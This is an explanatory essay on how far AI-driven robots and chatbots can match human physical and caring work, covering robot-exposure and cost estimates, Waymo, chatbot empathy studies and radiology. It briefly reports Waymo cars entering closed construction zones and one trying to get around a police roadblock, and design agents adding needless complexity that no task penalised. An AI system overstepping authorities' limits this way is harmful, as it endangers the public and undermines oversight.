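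AI could still reduce that work by getting designs right sooner. Correcting the simulator saved the MIT team from building many machines that would have failed, and the videos let agents fix most of the failures in a single round. But Nehme and colleagues didn't compare the agents with human engineers, who also learn from watching machines fail. So although their project shows that AI can take part in the cycle of building and testing, it doesn't show that AI shortens it.

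Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence on testing, because their robots reset the scene themselves and could carry on without a person. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to master the block-pushing task from about five hours to two, and the time for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight robots were therefore roughly two and a half times as fast as one. The agents spent more time reading one another's results, so each robot stood idle for longer, and the bill for model use rose faster than the number of robots. These tests also measured only whether a policy works, not how long the hardware lasts.

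Among other tasks, ENPIRE's robots learned to seat graphics chips in their sockets on a circuit board, a job that electronics factories need done in great numbers. In a few research projects, robots have also assembled brick structures that AI designed. These are small early steps toward machines that make machines, which would also have to wind motors, cut gears and wire a robot's arm. None of these studies followed a robot onto a production line or measured whether AI made robots cheaper to produce or less likely to break. Their results therefore can't show that AI has passed even the first stage of Anthropic's pattern in manufacturing, which is making human workers measurably faster.

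The MIT agents also made their designs harder to assemble than necessary. A typical successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the design that did the same job with the fewest pieces, and about 20 of its pieces had to go into places that earlier pieces blocked. The agents had no reason to avoid this, since no task rewarded ease of assembly.

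## Being able to do a job and being cheaper at it

A robot will take over a job only if it can do the work, it costs no more than a person would, and people both allow and want it to do the job. Amodei's remark to Kamath was only about ability, but for physical work, the economic upheaval he expects in the long run also depends on what robots cost.

Anthropic, Amodei's own company, has made the most detailed attempt to measure ability and cost separately. *What work can robots do?*, published on 30 September 2026, found that robots can do about three-quarters of the physical work in American jobs but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

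### Three-quarters of physical work

Anthropic analysed about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, and weighted them by how much time they take and how many people do them. Claude rated the tasks on four levels, according to how orderly a robot's surroundings have to be:

- No robot available today can do the task.
- A robot can do it only in a place built for robots, such as an assembly line.
- A robot can do it in a fairly orderly place where people also work, such as a warehouse.
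- A robot can do it where conditions change unpredictably, as on a street.

A task counts as exposed to robots even if a robot needs a specially built place to do it, and most of the exposed work is possible only in limited settings. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news article, gives the figures behind the headline. Physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time, and robots can do 74 percent of that:

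0.46 × 0.74 = 0.34

Robots can do work that fills 34 percent of all working time, and physical work that no robot can do fills another 12 percent. Together, robots and language models can do about 80 percent. At most 12 points of the remaining 20 are physical work, so at least 8 are non-physical work that language models can't do. Anthropic describes the remainder as highly interpersonal work and work that needs physical skills robots don't have.

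The 74 percent figure is compatible with the simulated humanoid's failure to get any laundry into a washing machine, because the two results measure different things. The humanoid was one general-purpose machine trying many chores in scenes it hadn't seen. A task counts in Anthropic's index if any robot can do it somewhere, so a machine that does one thing all day on a factory floor is enough. A thousand specialised machines could produce a very high score even if none of them were useful in a flat. The index also measures only whether a robot can do a task, which is a lower standard than doing it better than most humans.

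The differences between jobs are easier to interpret than the total. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not. Today's robots can do little nursing or repair work, even in highly controlled settings. This fits the doubts Goldberg and Brooks raised about hands and touch, since nurses and repairers spend much of the day handling things that differ each time.

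Anthropic also estimates how quickly the exposed share has grown. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. If that continued, the 26 percent of physical work now out of reach would shrink to

26 × 0.98^n percent

after n years. It would be about 21 percent after ten years, and it would take 34 years to halve. Progress at this rate would get robots to nearly everything only very slowly. But the rate describes decades in which people did the engineering without much help from AI.

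### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic used Claude to rate what robots can do. According to 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article about the study, it also used Claude to analyse the jobs and estimate working times and costs. In some cases Claude inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar work. The 34 percent and 0.3 percent figures were not measured in workplaces.

Rating 19,000 tasks would take human experts a very long time, so using a model is understandable. Across that many tasks, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes in the same direction do not. Manufacturers publish videos of robots succeeding and seldom of robots failing, so a model that relies on public material may consistently overrate robots. Inferring ability from similar work is also risky in robotics. GPT-6 Astra performed very differently at putting a block in a bowl and fitting a puzzle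 piece into its slot, although the two tasks look alike.

These errors would have to be very large to close the gap, though. Suppose robots can do the work that takes up 17 percent of working time, half of Claude's estimate, and are cost-competitive for 1.5 percent, five times its estimate. They would still be too expensive for more than nine-tenths of the work they could do.

The list of tasks is another source of error. It probably comes from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which is about that size. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from O*NET. They say a fuller list can change estimates of how exposed a job is to AI. The change could go either way, but small unlisted duties are presumably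 harder for robots than for people. A warehouse worker, for example, can calm an angry driver or find a missing pallet without any new equipment.

### What a robot's work costs

The price of the machine is only part of the comparison. Anthropic's estimates include buying and installing the robot, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, and compare the yearly cost of getting as much work done as a person would do. A simple version of such a calculation is

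C = (P/L + M + S) / q

where P is the price of the robot including installation, L is how many years it lasts, M is the yearly cost of maintenance and electricity, S is the yearly cost of supervision, and q is how much work the robot does in a year compared with one person.

In an invented example, a robot costs $150,000 to buy and install and lasts five years, or $30,000 a year. Maintenance and electricity add $12,000 a year and supervision $18,000, for a total of $60,000. If the robot does half as much work as a person, q is 0.5, and using robots to do one person's work costs $120,000 a year. A worker who costs $50,000 a year is far cheaper, even though the robot can do the job. If the same robot worked at a person's speed for two shifts a day, with no extra supervision or upkeep, q would be 2 and the cost of one person's work would fall to $30,000.

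Packing is one of the few jobs where the cost comparison favours robots. 최 reports that robots can do 97 percent of the work in packing jobs, and that Anthropic counts packing among the cost-competitive occupations. The work suits robots because the items come to them and the movements repeat.

A robot with a camera and AI can make a weld, but a welder also moves large parts, lines them up, climbs ladders to reach awkward places and inspects the finished joint. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as the human welder. Many factories have instead bought robots for the welding alone and kept people for the rest, which makes those people more productive.

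Anthropic also found that the workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. Low pay makes it harder for a robot to be cheaper than the worker, because replacing the worker saves less in wages. A robot would save more in nursing, but robots can't yet do that work.

The 0.3 percent figure probably understates how often robots have become cheaper than people, because a list of what workers do today mostly leaves out what machines have already taken over. Car companies moved most spot welding on vehicle bodies to robots decades ago, so hardly any human workers still do it. When a robot becomes clearly cheaper, employers tend to install it, and the task disappears from the list. The share of remaining tasks that robots could do more cheaply might therefore stay low even as robots took over a lot of work.

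This may help explain why, over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. Robots could hardly have caused this if they had almost never been worth buying. They may have caused some of it by taking over tasks that people no longer do, but the finding doesn't establish that. Foreign competition, weaker trade unions and machines too simple to count as robots also hurt factory jobs, and they affected many of the same workers.

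### How fast prices would have to fall

Anthropic estimates that robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10 percent of job tasks if their prices follow past trends. 최 gives the trend as a fall of about 3 percent a year. After 40 years at that rate, the price would be

0.97^40 ≈ 0.30

of today's, or about 30 percent. The time needed to reach this level with a different yearly fall, d, is

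n = ln(0.30) / ln(1 − d)

The same formula with 0.20 in place of 0.30 gives the time until automating a welder's whole job costs the same as the welder, since the cost would have to fall to a fifth. These are the results, if wages and everything else stay as they are and all of the robot's costs fall together:

| Yearly fall in price | Years until robots are cost-competitive for 10% of tasks | Years until a welder's whole job costs the same |
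|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 | 7 |

The timing depends heavily on the rate. At 3 percent a year, a 25-year-old forklift driver will have retired before a tenth of today's work is cheaper to automate. At 20 percent a year, the driver will be about 30 when that happens.

A 20 percent price cut, which would take about seven years at the historical rate, raises the share of working time for which robots are cost-competitive from 0.3 percent to only 0.8 percent. Almost all of the growth to 10 percent comes from further price cuts. Even at 10 percent, robots would be cheaper for less than a third of the work they can already do, which fills 34 percent of working time.

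The 40-year estimate is good evidence against the idea that robots are about to replace a third of the workforce, but it doesn't refute Amodei. It assumes that prices will keep falling as they did when human engineers designed and programmed robots without much help. Amodei argues that AI will make people better at this work, so anyone who uses the estimate to refute him is already assuming that he is wrong. The 12-year and 5-year results can't be used to support him either without evidence that AI cuts prices that fast, and so far there is very little.

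Prices could also fall faster without AI's help. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law after an aircraft engineer who described it in 1936. If each doubling cut robot prices by 20 percent and the total number built doubled every seven years, prices would fall by about 3 percent a year. They would fall by about 11 percent a year if the total doubled every 22 months, which is roughly how fast Epoch AI's figures imply that output of established types is growing, and by about 22 percent if it doubled every 11 months, as for four-legged robots. The 20 percent is a guess, and it is too high if robot costs fall less with scale than those of other products. If established types are still getting only 3 percent cheaper each year while output doubles every 22 months, each doubling cuts the price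 by only about 5 percent, and the wait is still 40 years.

### What the price arithmetic leaves out

中村 notes that Anthropic's study also calculated what would happen if progress sped up, but it held wages and the content of jobs fixed. Both could change a great deal in 40 years.

If robots became 3 percent cheaper each year and pay rose by 1 percent, the cost of a robot relative to a worker would fall to 30 percent of today's level in about 30 years, instead of the 40 it would take if pay stayed flat. If pay fell by 1 percent a year, it would take about 60. AI could raise pay by making the whole economy richer, or lower it by sending many former office workers looking for physical jobs. In the second case, rapid progress in AI would protect some physical jobs from robots for a while, but at lower wages.

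Employers can also change the job to suit the robot. They can move the shelves, redesign a product so that it snaps together, or divide a welder's duties so that a machine handles the joints and a lower-paid worker does the lifting. Binder made a similar point about factories designed around human hands. These changes would let robots into workplaces where they don't suit the job as it is now done, but the changes also cost money, and a small firm may not have enough work to justify them.

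A robot's work can become cheaper even if its hardware price stays the same, which is the most important omission in the price arithmetic. In the invented example above, cutting the installed price by 70 percent would reduce the yearly cost from $60,000 to $39,000. Because the robot does half as much as a person, one person's work would still cost $78,000, well above the worker's $50,000. If the installed price instead stayed the same, but better AI made the robot as productive as a person and cut supervision by two-thirds, one person's work would cost $48,000 a year, slightly less than the worker.

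This matters for Amodei's argument because installation includes connecting to the robot and writing its software, where AI already helps most. A policy that fails less often also needs less supervision. So AI could make a robot's work cheaper well before it makes motors or gears cheaper. But installation also includes a lot of physical work, such as fitting guards and moving conveyors, and AI won't reduce that by much until robots can do it themselves.

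Running a frontier model is also expensive for now. Playground's figures for the hardest tasks work out to $230 an hour, excluding the robot, which is several times what a warehouse worker costs. But the cost of running models has been falling far faster than 3 percent a year, and a company that needs the same job done all day can have the model write a program once and then run that program without the model.

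### Humanoids in 2026

Much of the public interest is in humanoid robots, which have the advantage of fitting into workplaces and homes already built for people. Alexander (2026) reports in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is in early production and that the humanoid maker Agility is now a public company.

Neither Tesla's early production nor Agility's stock listing is evidence that a humanoid can do a job for less money than a person. Early production shows that Tesla can build the machines, and a listing shows that investors will buy the shares, possibly because of what they hope the robots will do later. Agility's listing may become more informative, because public companies must publish accounts, and these should eventually show whether it earns more from its robots' work than it spends providing it.

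Some humanoid robots are already cheap to buy compared with a worker's pay. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree launched the basic version of its G1 in 2024 at $16,000. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, at $20,000, and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Spread over five years, NEO's price is $4,000 a year. If the robot needed two hours of help a day from a remote operator paid $20 an hour, that would add $14,600 a year, more than three times the robot's own annual cost.

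Making the body of a robot like this cheaper would achieve little, because even a free NEO would be expensive if somebody had to steer it. This gives some support to Amodei's unstated premise that robots mainly lack skill, though the support would be stronger if the cheap bodies were also good enough. Artificial Analysis used a virtual G1 in its trial, and a human operator using that robot's hands would probably also have struggled with the laundry, though less than the models did. Hands good enough to satisfy Brooks might cost far more than $20,000 at first.

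Alexander argues that the risk of automation "hides in the aggregate". An employer who compares a robot with a worker takes that worker's wage as given. If thousands of employers all choose the robot, wages may fall, which changes the comparison for everyone. This is another reason to be careful with estimates that hold pay constant.

### Waymo and the freeways

Robotaxis are the best test of whether being good at a job is enough, because one company, Waymo, now has a long record of running cars in public with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

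Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This compares Waymo's cars with human drivers as a group. A minority of reckless, drunk or very inexperienced drivers cause more than their share of crashes, so a car could beat the average without being safer than most drivers. The difference is 82 percent, though, which is large enough that Waymo's cars are probably safer than most drivers too, if the company chose a fair comparison. Waymo has an interest in the result, but 270 million miles is far more evidence than exists for any robot that works with its hands.

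On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still driving on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

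Waymo's overall safety figure doesn't establish that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. The cars have presumably driven most of their miles on city streets, and a mistake at freeway speed is much more dangerous. If the safety advantage does hold on freeways, sending those passengers back to human drivers will cause injuries that the ban was supposed to prevent. That would support reading the ban as an overreaction to a few strange incidents, given that human drivers continue to kill people.

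There is also good reason to treat a fleet differently from a person. When one driver tries to get around a police roadblock, the police can deal with that driver, and the incident reveals little about anyone else on the road. Cars that share software share its faults, so the same mistake may recur wherever a similar closure appears. Several of Waymo's cars made the same kind of mistake. The company had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one had no fix yet. Shared software also allows a fix to reach the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers.

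The number of rides shows that many people are willing to use a robot driver, but not that the robot is cheaper than a human driver, since a subsidiary of a rich company can sell rides below cost while it grows. Waymo still needs people to clean, charge and repair its cars and to help when one gets stuck. The cost of this work would go in the formula under maintenance or supervision.

California's ban doesn't make Amodei's prediction less likely to be true, because a car can drive better than most people even where it is banned. But the ban does show that his prediction could come true without the consequences listeners tend to infer from it, such as the end of driving as a job. It also shows that a government can give partial permission, for city streets but not freeways, and can later withdraw it.

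Robots that work in homes and hospitals will have a harder time getting permission to operate. Regulators could judge Waymo on crashes, which are fairly easy to count and compare with police and insurance records. Nobody has a comparable count of how often human carers nearly drop a patient or leave a knife within a child's reach. Manufacturers can't rely on written tests of a model either, since Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that these can greatly overestimate how safe the model is in a robot. Somebody would have to build a safety record by running robots around people, at first with a person standing by each robot, and that person's pay would be part of the cost.

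## The human touch and the work people may keep

A few minutes after Amodei said AI might become better than most people at the human touch, Kamath asked him what a 25-year-old in India should study. Amodei recommended work that involves relating to people, work in the physical world, and jobs that combine both with analytical skill. In The Singju Post's transcript, he also suggested the semiconductor industry and said critical thinking may matter most.

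The two statements don't contradict each other, because Kamath asked about doing well financially "in the next decade" and the prediction was about the long run. But someone who trains as a nurse at 25 will probably want to work into the 2060s, and Amodei didn't say what would happen after the first decade.

Shortly before making the prediction, Amodei said that knowing how institutions work would stay valuable "in the long run", and that some human-centred element would always be important. These remarks are harder to reconcile with the prediction that AI may become better at almost everything. For both to hold, people's contribution must stay valuable even after AI has overtaken them. This could happen because customers want a human being, or because machines are more profitably used for other work.

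Whether people keep such work also depends on what "the human touch" means. It can mean communicating with care, looking after someone's body, or having a person do the work. An AI could become better than people at the first two without being a person.

### Caring words

AI has made the most progress in written communication. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' and clinicians' replies to patients. In 13 of them, raters found the chatbot significantly more empathetic. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Across the 13 studies with usable figures, chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average chatbot reply would score higher than about four-fifths of the clinicians' replies. The review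 *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) describes a similar pattern in eight studies.

The pooled studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind today's models, so they may understate what AI can now do in writing. But their design also favored AI, because most raters were outsiders reading text rather than the patients who had asked for help, and text leaves out facial expressions and tone of voice. Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated scales, often a single question.

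Several studies also took the human replies from Reddit, where doctors answer strangers for free. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) asked trained coders to examine 65 of these replies, each paired with a chatbot's. The doctors' replies seemed more rushed, averaging 2.4 on a three-point scale against the chatbot's 1.1. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the chatbot's lead over plastic surgeons and their staff was no longer significant when it kept its replies brief. So raters' judgments of empathy partly reflect how much time a reply seems to have been given. Chatbots still have an advantage there, since they can give patients as much time as they want.

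AI's lead in empathy ratings also depends on the quality of the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) first compared AI with undergraduate research assistants, and AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. When they instead used replies from trained crisis responders, or replies that raters had picked for quality, the lead fell to about 0.2. For short written messages, AI therefore seems to meet Amodei's standard of "better than most humans", and it is roughly level with people who are good at writing them.

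In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat. Only people who had wanted an AI rated it clearly better than others rated the human listeners. People who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated it about the same as others rated the humans, although they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference probably came from what people expected.

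The human listeners were untrained strangers. A fairer test of nursing would compare AI with a nurse who has looked after the same patient for months and can see that something is wrong before the patient mentions it.

### Looking after a body

Brooks and Anthropic's study of robots both suggest that robots are much worse at physical care than chatbots are at kind words. Japan has probably tried hardest to change this, because it has many old people and too few carers. In 2015 the research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a robot that could lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, but it never became a product. In February 2025, Reuters reported on Airec, a 150-kilogram humanoid robot from Waseda University that rolled a man onto his side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. The professor in charge didn't expect care homes to use it until about 2030.

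Simpler machines are on sale, but they don't always save work. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out robots, and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff stopped using one robot, Hug, which helped to lift residents, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. A Japanese survey of more than 9,000 care institutions found that only about a tenth had introduced any care robot by 2019. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied 860 Japanese nursing homes and found that those with robots tended to employ more carers, mainly on flexible contracts. Homes that were already growing may have been more likely to buy robots, so the study doesn't prove that robots create care jobs, but it found no sign that they replaced carers.

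Paro, the best-tested care robot, does no physical work. It is a furry robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. In an Australian trial with 415 people with dementia, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues compared it with ordinary care and with the same seal switched off. Paro improved mood somewhat compared with ordinary care, but it was better than the switched-off seal only at holding people's attention, so much of the comfort apparently came from having something soft to hold.

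Better care robots are still possible. The main obstacles are those Goldberg and Brooks describe for robot hands in general, with the added difficulty that a patient's body is fragile, may be in pain and may move suddenly. Some people might prefer a machine for the most private tasks. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the people who chose AI mostly expected it to judge them less than a person would, and someone who needs help on the toilet might feel the same. For now, an untrained relative is better than any robot at most of this work.

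### Wanting a person to do it

Researchers can measure the value of human authorship by keeping the words the same and changing the name on them. Ruben and colleagues showed each of 1,454 people one reply to a patient's question, and told some of them the truth about who wrote it and others the opposite. These are the average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Readers believed a doctor wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
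|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People rated replies about 0.3 points higher when they were credited to a doctor, whoever had written them, and about 1.0 point higher when the chatbot had written them. When the replies were correctly labeled, the chatbot's still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58, so the preference for a human author was too small to make up for a worse reply.

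Other experiments have mostly found that the label matters. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) cites nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which identical AI replies seemed more empathetic and supportive when people thought a human had written them. An earlier experiment, summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), found that the label effect was large enough to cancel AI's lead, so AI and human replies made people feel equally heard when labelled honestly. However, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that people preferred AI's relationship advice whatever the label, though 31 percent of those participants failed a question checking their memory of the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

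Wenger and colleagues repeatedly let people choose between a human's reply and an AI's, knowing which was which. In their first three experiments, people picked the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. But in experiments by Shi and colleagues, 63 to 76 percent of people preferred to talk to AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation with a stranger makes people worry more about being judged than a single written reply does. People in both sets of experiments paid nothing for either option, and a narrow preference for a human may disappear when the human costs a hundred dollars an hour and the AI costs almost nothing.

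The preference for humans may also weaken as people use AI. After five minutes with an AI, 70 percent of people said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had just talked to a person. This held even for people who had originally wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues found that daily chats shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. If this continues over years, the preference for human company will protect careers less than it seems to today.

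People may also want a person for a deeper reason, which ratings may not capture. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (2025) argues that chatbots aren't empathetic, however good their replies. It bases this on recognition, which is roughly one person's acknowledgement of another. On this view, better wording doesn't help, because the patient wants somebody to care and the chatbot can only write as if it cares. Chess is a milder example. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, but people still pay to watch humans play.

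"Better" has no clear meaning for this third part of the human touch. If a widow wants a priest at her husband's funeral, a machine that speaks more movingly doesn't do the job better than the priest. Amodei's prediction could come true here only in the sense that people stop minding whether a human does the work.

### The radiologists

Amodei cited radiology as a job that survived thanks to its human side. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton has since retreated, saying he had meant only image analysis.

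Amodei is right that the number of radiologists has not fallen. The United States had 36,493 in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chart 2. Total number of radiologists mainly providing patient care, 2000–19*. In a separate count, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the number rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, slightly faster than the population. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals have trouble filling posts. In Britain, three-quarters of radiology departments use AI to identify features in scans, but the country is still 2,300 radiologists short, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*.

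He also said that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which is true on many tests but less true in hospitals. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa explains that most models look for one condition in one type of image. Their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they weren't trained on. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

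AI does help radiologists in daily practice. In a trial described in AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, radiologists who worked from AI-drafted reports could do 79 shifts' worth of work in 67, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The same model screened 97,651 studies for unexpected collapsed lungs. It caught 78 of them, or 72.7 percent, so it must have missed about 29. AuntMinnie reported in September 2026 that an AI tool in Rotterdam shortened reporting time on chest scans by almost 15 percent overall, but emergency scans took 7.1 percent longer.

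Amodei was wrong about what radiologists do now. He said that the most technical part of the job had gone away and that they walk patients through their scans instead. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages two studies of how radiologists spend their time. Performing and interpreting scans took up 66.7 percent, and talking to patients took up 0.2 percent, or a little over a minute in a ten-hour day. The studies were small, with 14 radiologists in one and a single trainee specialist in the other, and they don't measure the effect of recent AI. Mousa cites 36 percent for interpreting images, but she too writes that radiologists speak to patients only occasionally. Some radiologists perform procedures on patients, but they did so before AI.

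Radiologists noticed Amodei's mistake. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*, Dallas neuroradiologist Ben White objects to Amodei describing in the past tense something that "simply has not happened".

So radiologists have kept their jobs for reasons other than bedside manner. Medicare and Medicaid, America's big public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Above all, doctors keep ordering more scans, partly because scans have become faster and cheaper. The head of New York's public hospitals has said that AI could replace "a great deal" of radiologists if the rules allowed it. The head of radiology for Los Angeles County calls this unrealistic in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference in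 April 2026.

Growing demand may not protect them indefinitely. Langlotz estimates, partly from his own judgement, that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. He expects growth in scanning to more than make up for it. To offset a cut of 33 percent, the number of scans would have to grow by

1 / (1 − 0.33) − 1 ≈ 49 percent

The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade. At that pace it would grow by about 41 percent in five years, slightly less than the 50 percent needed to keep radiologists' hours the same if AI took over one-third of them. The current shortage of radiologists would easily make up the difference, and Langlotz considers his one-third estimate near the upper end of what is likely. But if AI took over two-thirds of the hours, the number of scans would have to triple.

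### Five percent of a task

Amodei gave young people another reason for hope, which he called comparative advantage. If a person does only 5 percent of a task and AI does the other 95, he said, the person becomes 20 times more productive. This is Amdahl's law from the worker's point of view, and it assumes that AI's share takes no time. With 1 percent left to do, the person would be 100 times as productive. By this reasoning, the person becomes more important as their share shrinks, until it reaches zero and there is no human work left to multiply.

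Being 20 times as productive doesn't guarantee a job, either. If customers want twice as much as before, and each worker can produce 20 times as much, employers need only a tenth of the workers. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, is more optimistic. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors whose tasks AI takes over will spend more time on their other tasks, just as accountants moved into giving advice when spreadsheets took over their calculations. He thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI makes the leap to AGI, which is close to what Amodei expects.

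Comparative advantage in the strict sense, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817 with an example about English cloth and Portuguese wine, is a different argument from Amodei's, and it doesn't stop at zero. It says that two parties gain from dividing the work even if one of them is better at everything. Take an invented machine that is better than a person at both writing reports and visiting the old:

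| Output per hour | Reports | Home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a town has ten hours of machine time and ten hours of human time, and needs ten visits. If the machine makes the visits, it spends five hours on them and writes 500 reports in the other five, while people write ten more. If people make the visits, the machine writes 1,000 reports. The town gets nearly twice as many reports by having people make the visits, even though the machine makes them twice as fast.

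So people still have something useful to do. What they earn is another matter. In an hour, a person does what the machine would do in half an hour, so nobody who is indifferent between the two will pay the person more than half the price of a machine-hour:

highest wage = price of a machine-hour × (person's output / machine's output)

If a machine-hour costs $100, the person can earn up to $50. If it costs $4, the person can earn at most $2. Comparative advantage means the person still has work, but they may be unable to live on the pay.

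Economists disagree mainly about whether machine time will stay expensive. Noah Smith, an economist who writes a popular newsletter, argued in 2024 that it could, because chips and energy are limited and every hour of AI time will have some very valuable use. People could then have plenty of well-paid work even if AI is better at all of it. He accepts that this might not happen if AI competes with people for energy and other basic resources.

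Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a less reassuring conclusion in a 2024 paper on the transition to AGI. In their model, tasks are automated in order of difficulty. Wages can rise for a long time while some tasks remain out of reach, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything. Horses are the usual historical warning. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that working horses could have kept their jobs at some wage after engines arrived, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. If robots could copy themselves every year or so, as Binder calculates, machine time might become very cheap, and Smith's argument would be much weaker.

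The formula applies only when the customer doesn't mind whether a person or a machine does the work. If someone insists on a human carer, a cheap machine doesn't limit the carer's pay, so the preference for people may protect wages better than comparative advantage does. But pay then depends on how many customers can afford a human carer and how many people want the job. If millions of former office workers follow Amodei's advice and retrain to look after people, the work could be secure but badly paid, as care work already is in many countries.

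## How long the long run might be

Amodei gave no date for his prediction, though how much it matters to a 25-year-old choosing a career depends mostly on when it happens. "In the long run" could mean 2032, when that person would be 31, or some year after their death. Forecasts of something like what he described range from 2027 to 2116.

### Scoring a claim with no deadline

Researchers who study forecasting often grade a forecast with the Brier score. If the forecaster gave a probability p, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

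(p − x)²

and lower is better. Suppose "maybe even likely" means 55 percent. Amodei would score about 0.20 if his prediction came true and 0.30 if it failed, while someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Even a clear result would therefore reveal little about his judgement.

Because the prediction has no deadline, it could come true but could never be shown to have failed. It also fits almost any rate of progress. If machines had a 10 percent chance each year of reaching the standard, they would more likely than not reach it within seven years. At 1 percent a year, that would take 69 years. "Likely in the long run" is true in both cases, but only the seven-year case should worry someone training as a plumber today.

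To be scored, the prediction needs a deadline and a test. For example, someone could draw 100 tasks at random from the physical and social tasks people do at work and at home. For each task, a few randomly chosen adults would get a day's instruction and then compete with the best machine available in 2040, whatever it cost. The prediction would count as true if machines beat the typical adult at 95 or more of the tasks. This test stays close to Amodei's "most humans" and "basically everything", but the year and the threshold of 95 are invented, and changing either could change the result. Machines might pass many years later if they had to beat people who do each task for a living. Tasks such as comforting a patient would need patients as judges, and their verdicts might depend on whether they knew which helper was the machine.

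### What AI researchers expect

A project led by Katja Grace has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, four of them since 2016. The title of the newest, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that expectations have moved closer again. But the researchers answered in late 2024, and AI has already overtaken some of their forecasts. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026), but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

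In the earlier rounds, AI Impacts asked about two events that sound almost the same and got very different answers. These are the years in which the researchers, taken together, gave each event a 50 percent chance of having happened:

| Survey | Researchers | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
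| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

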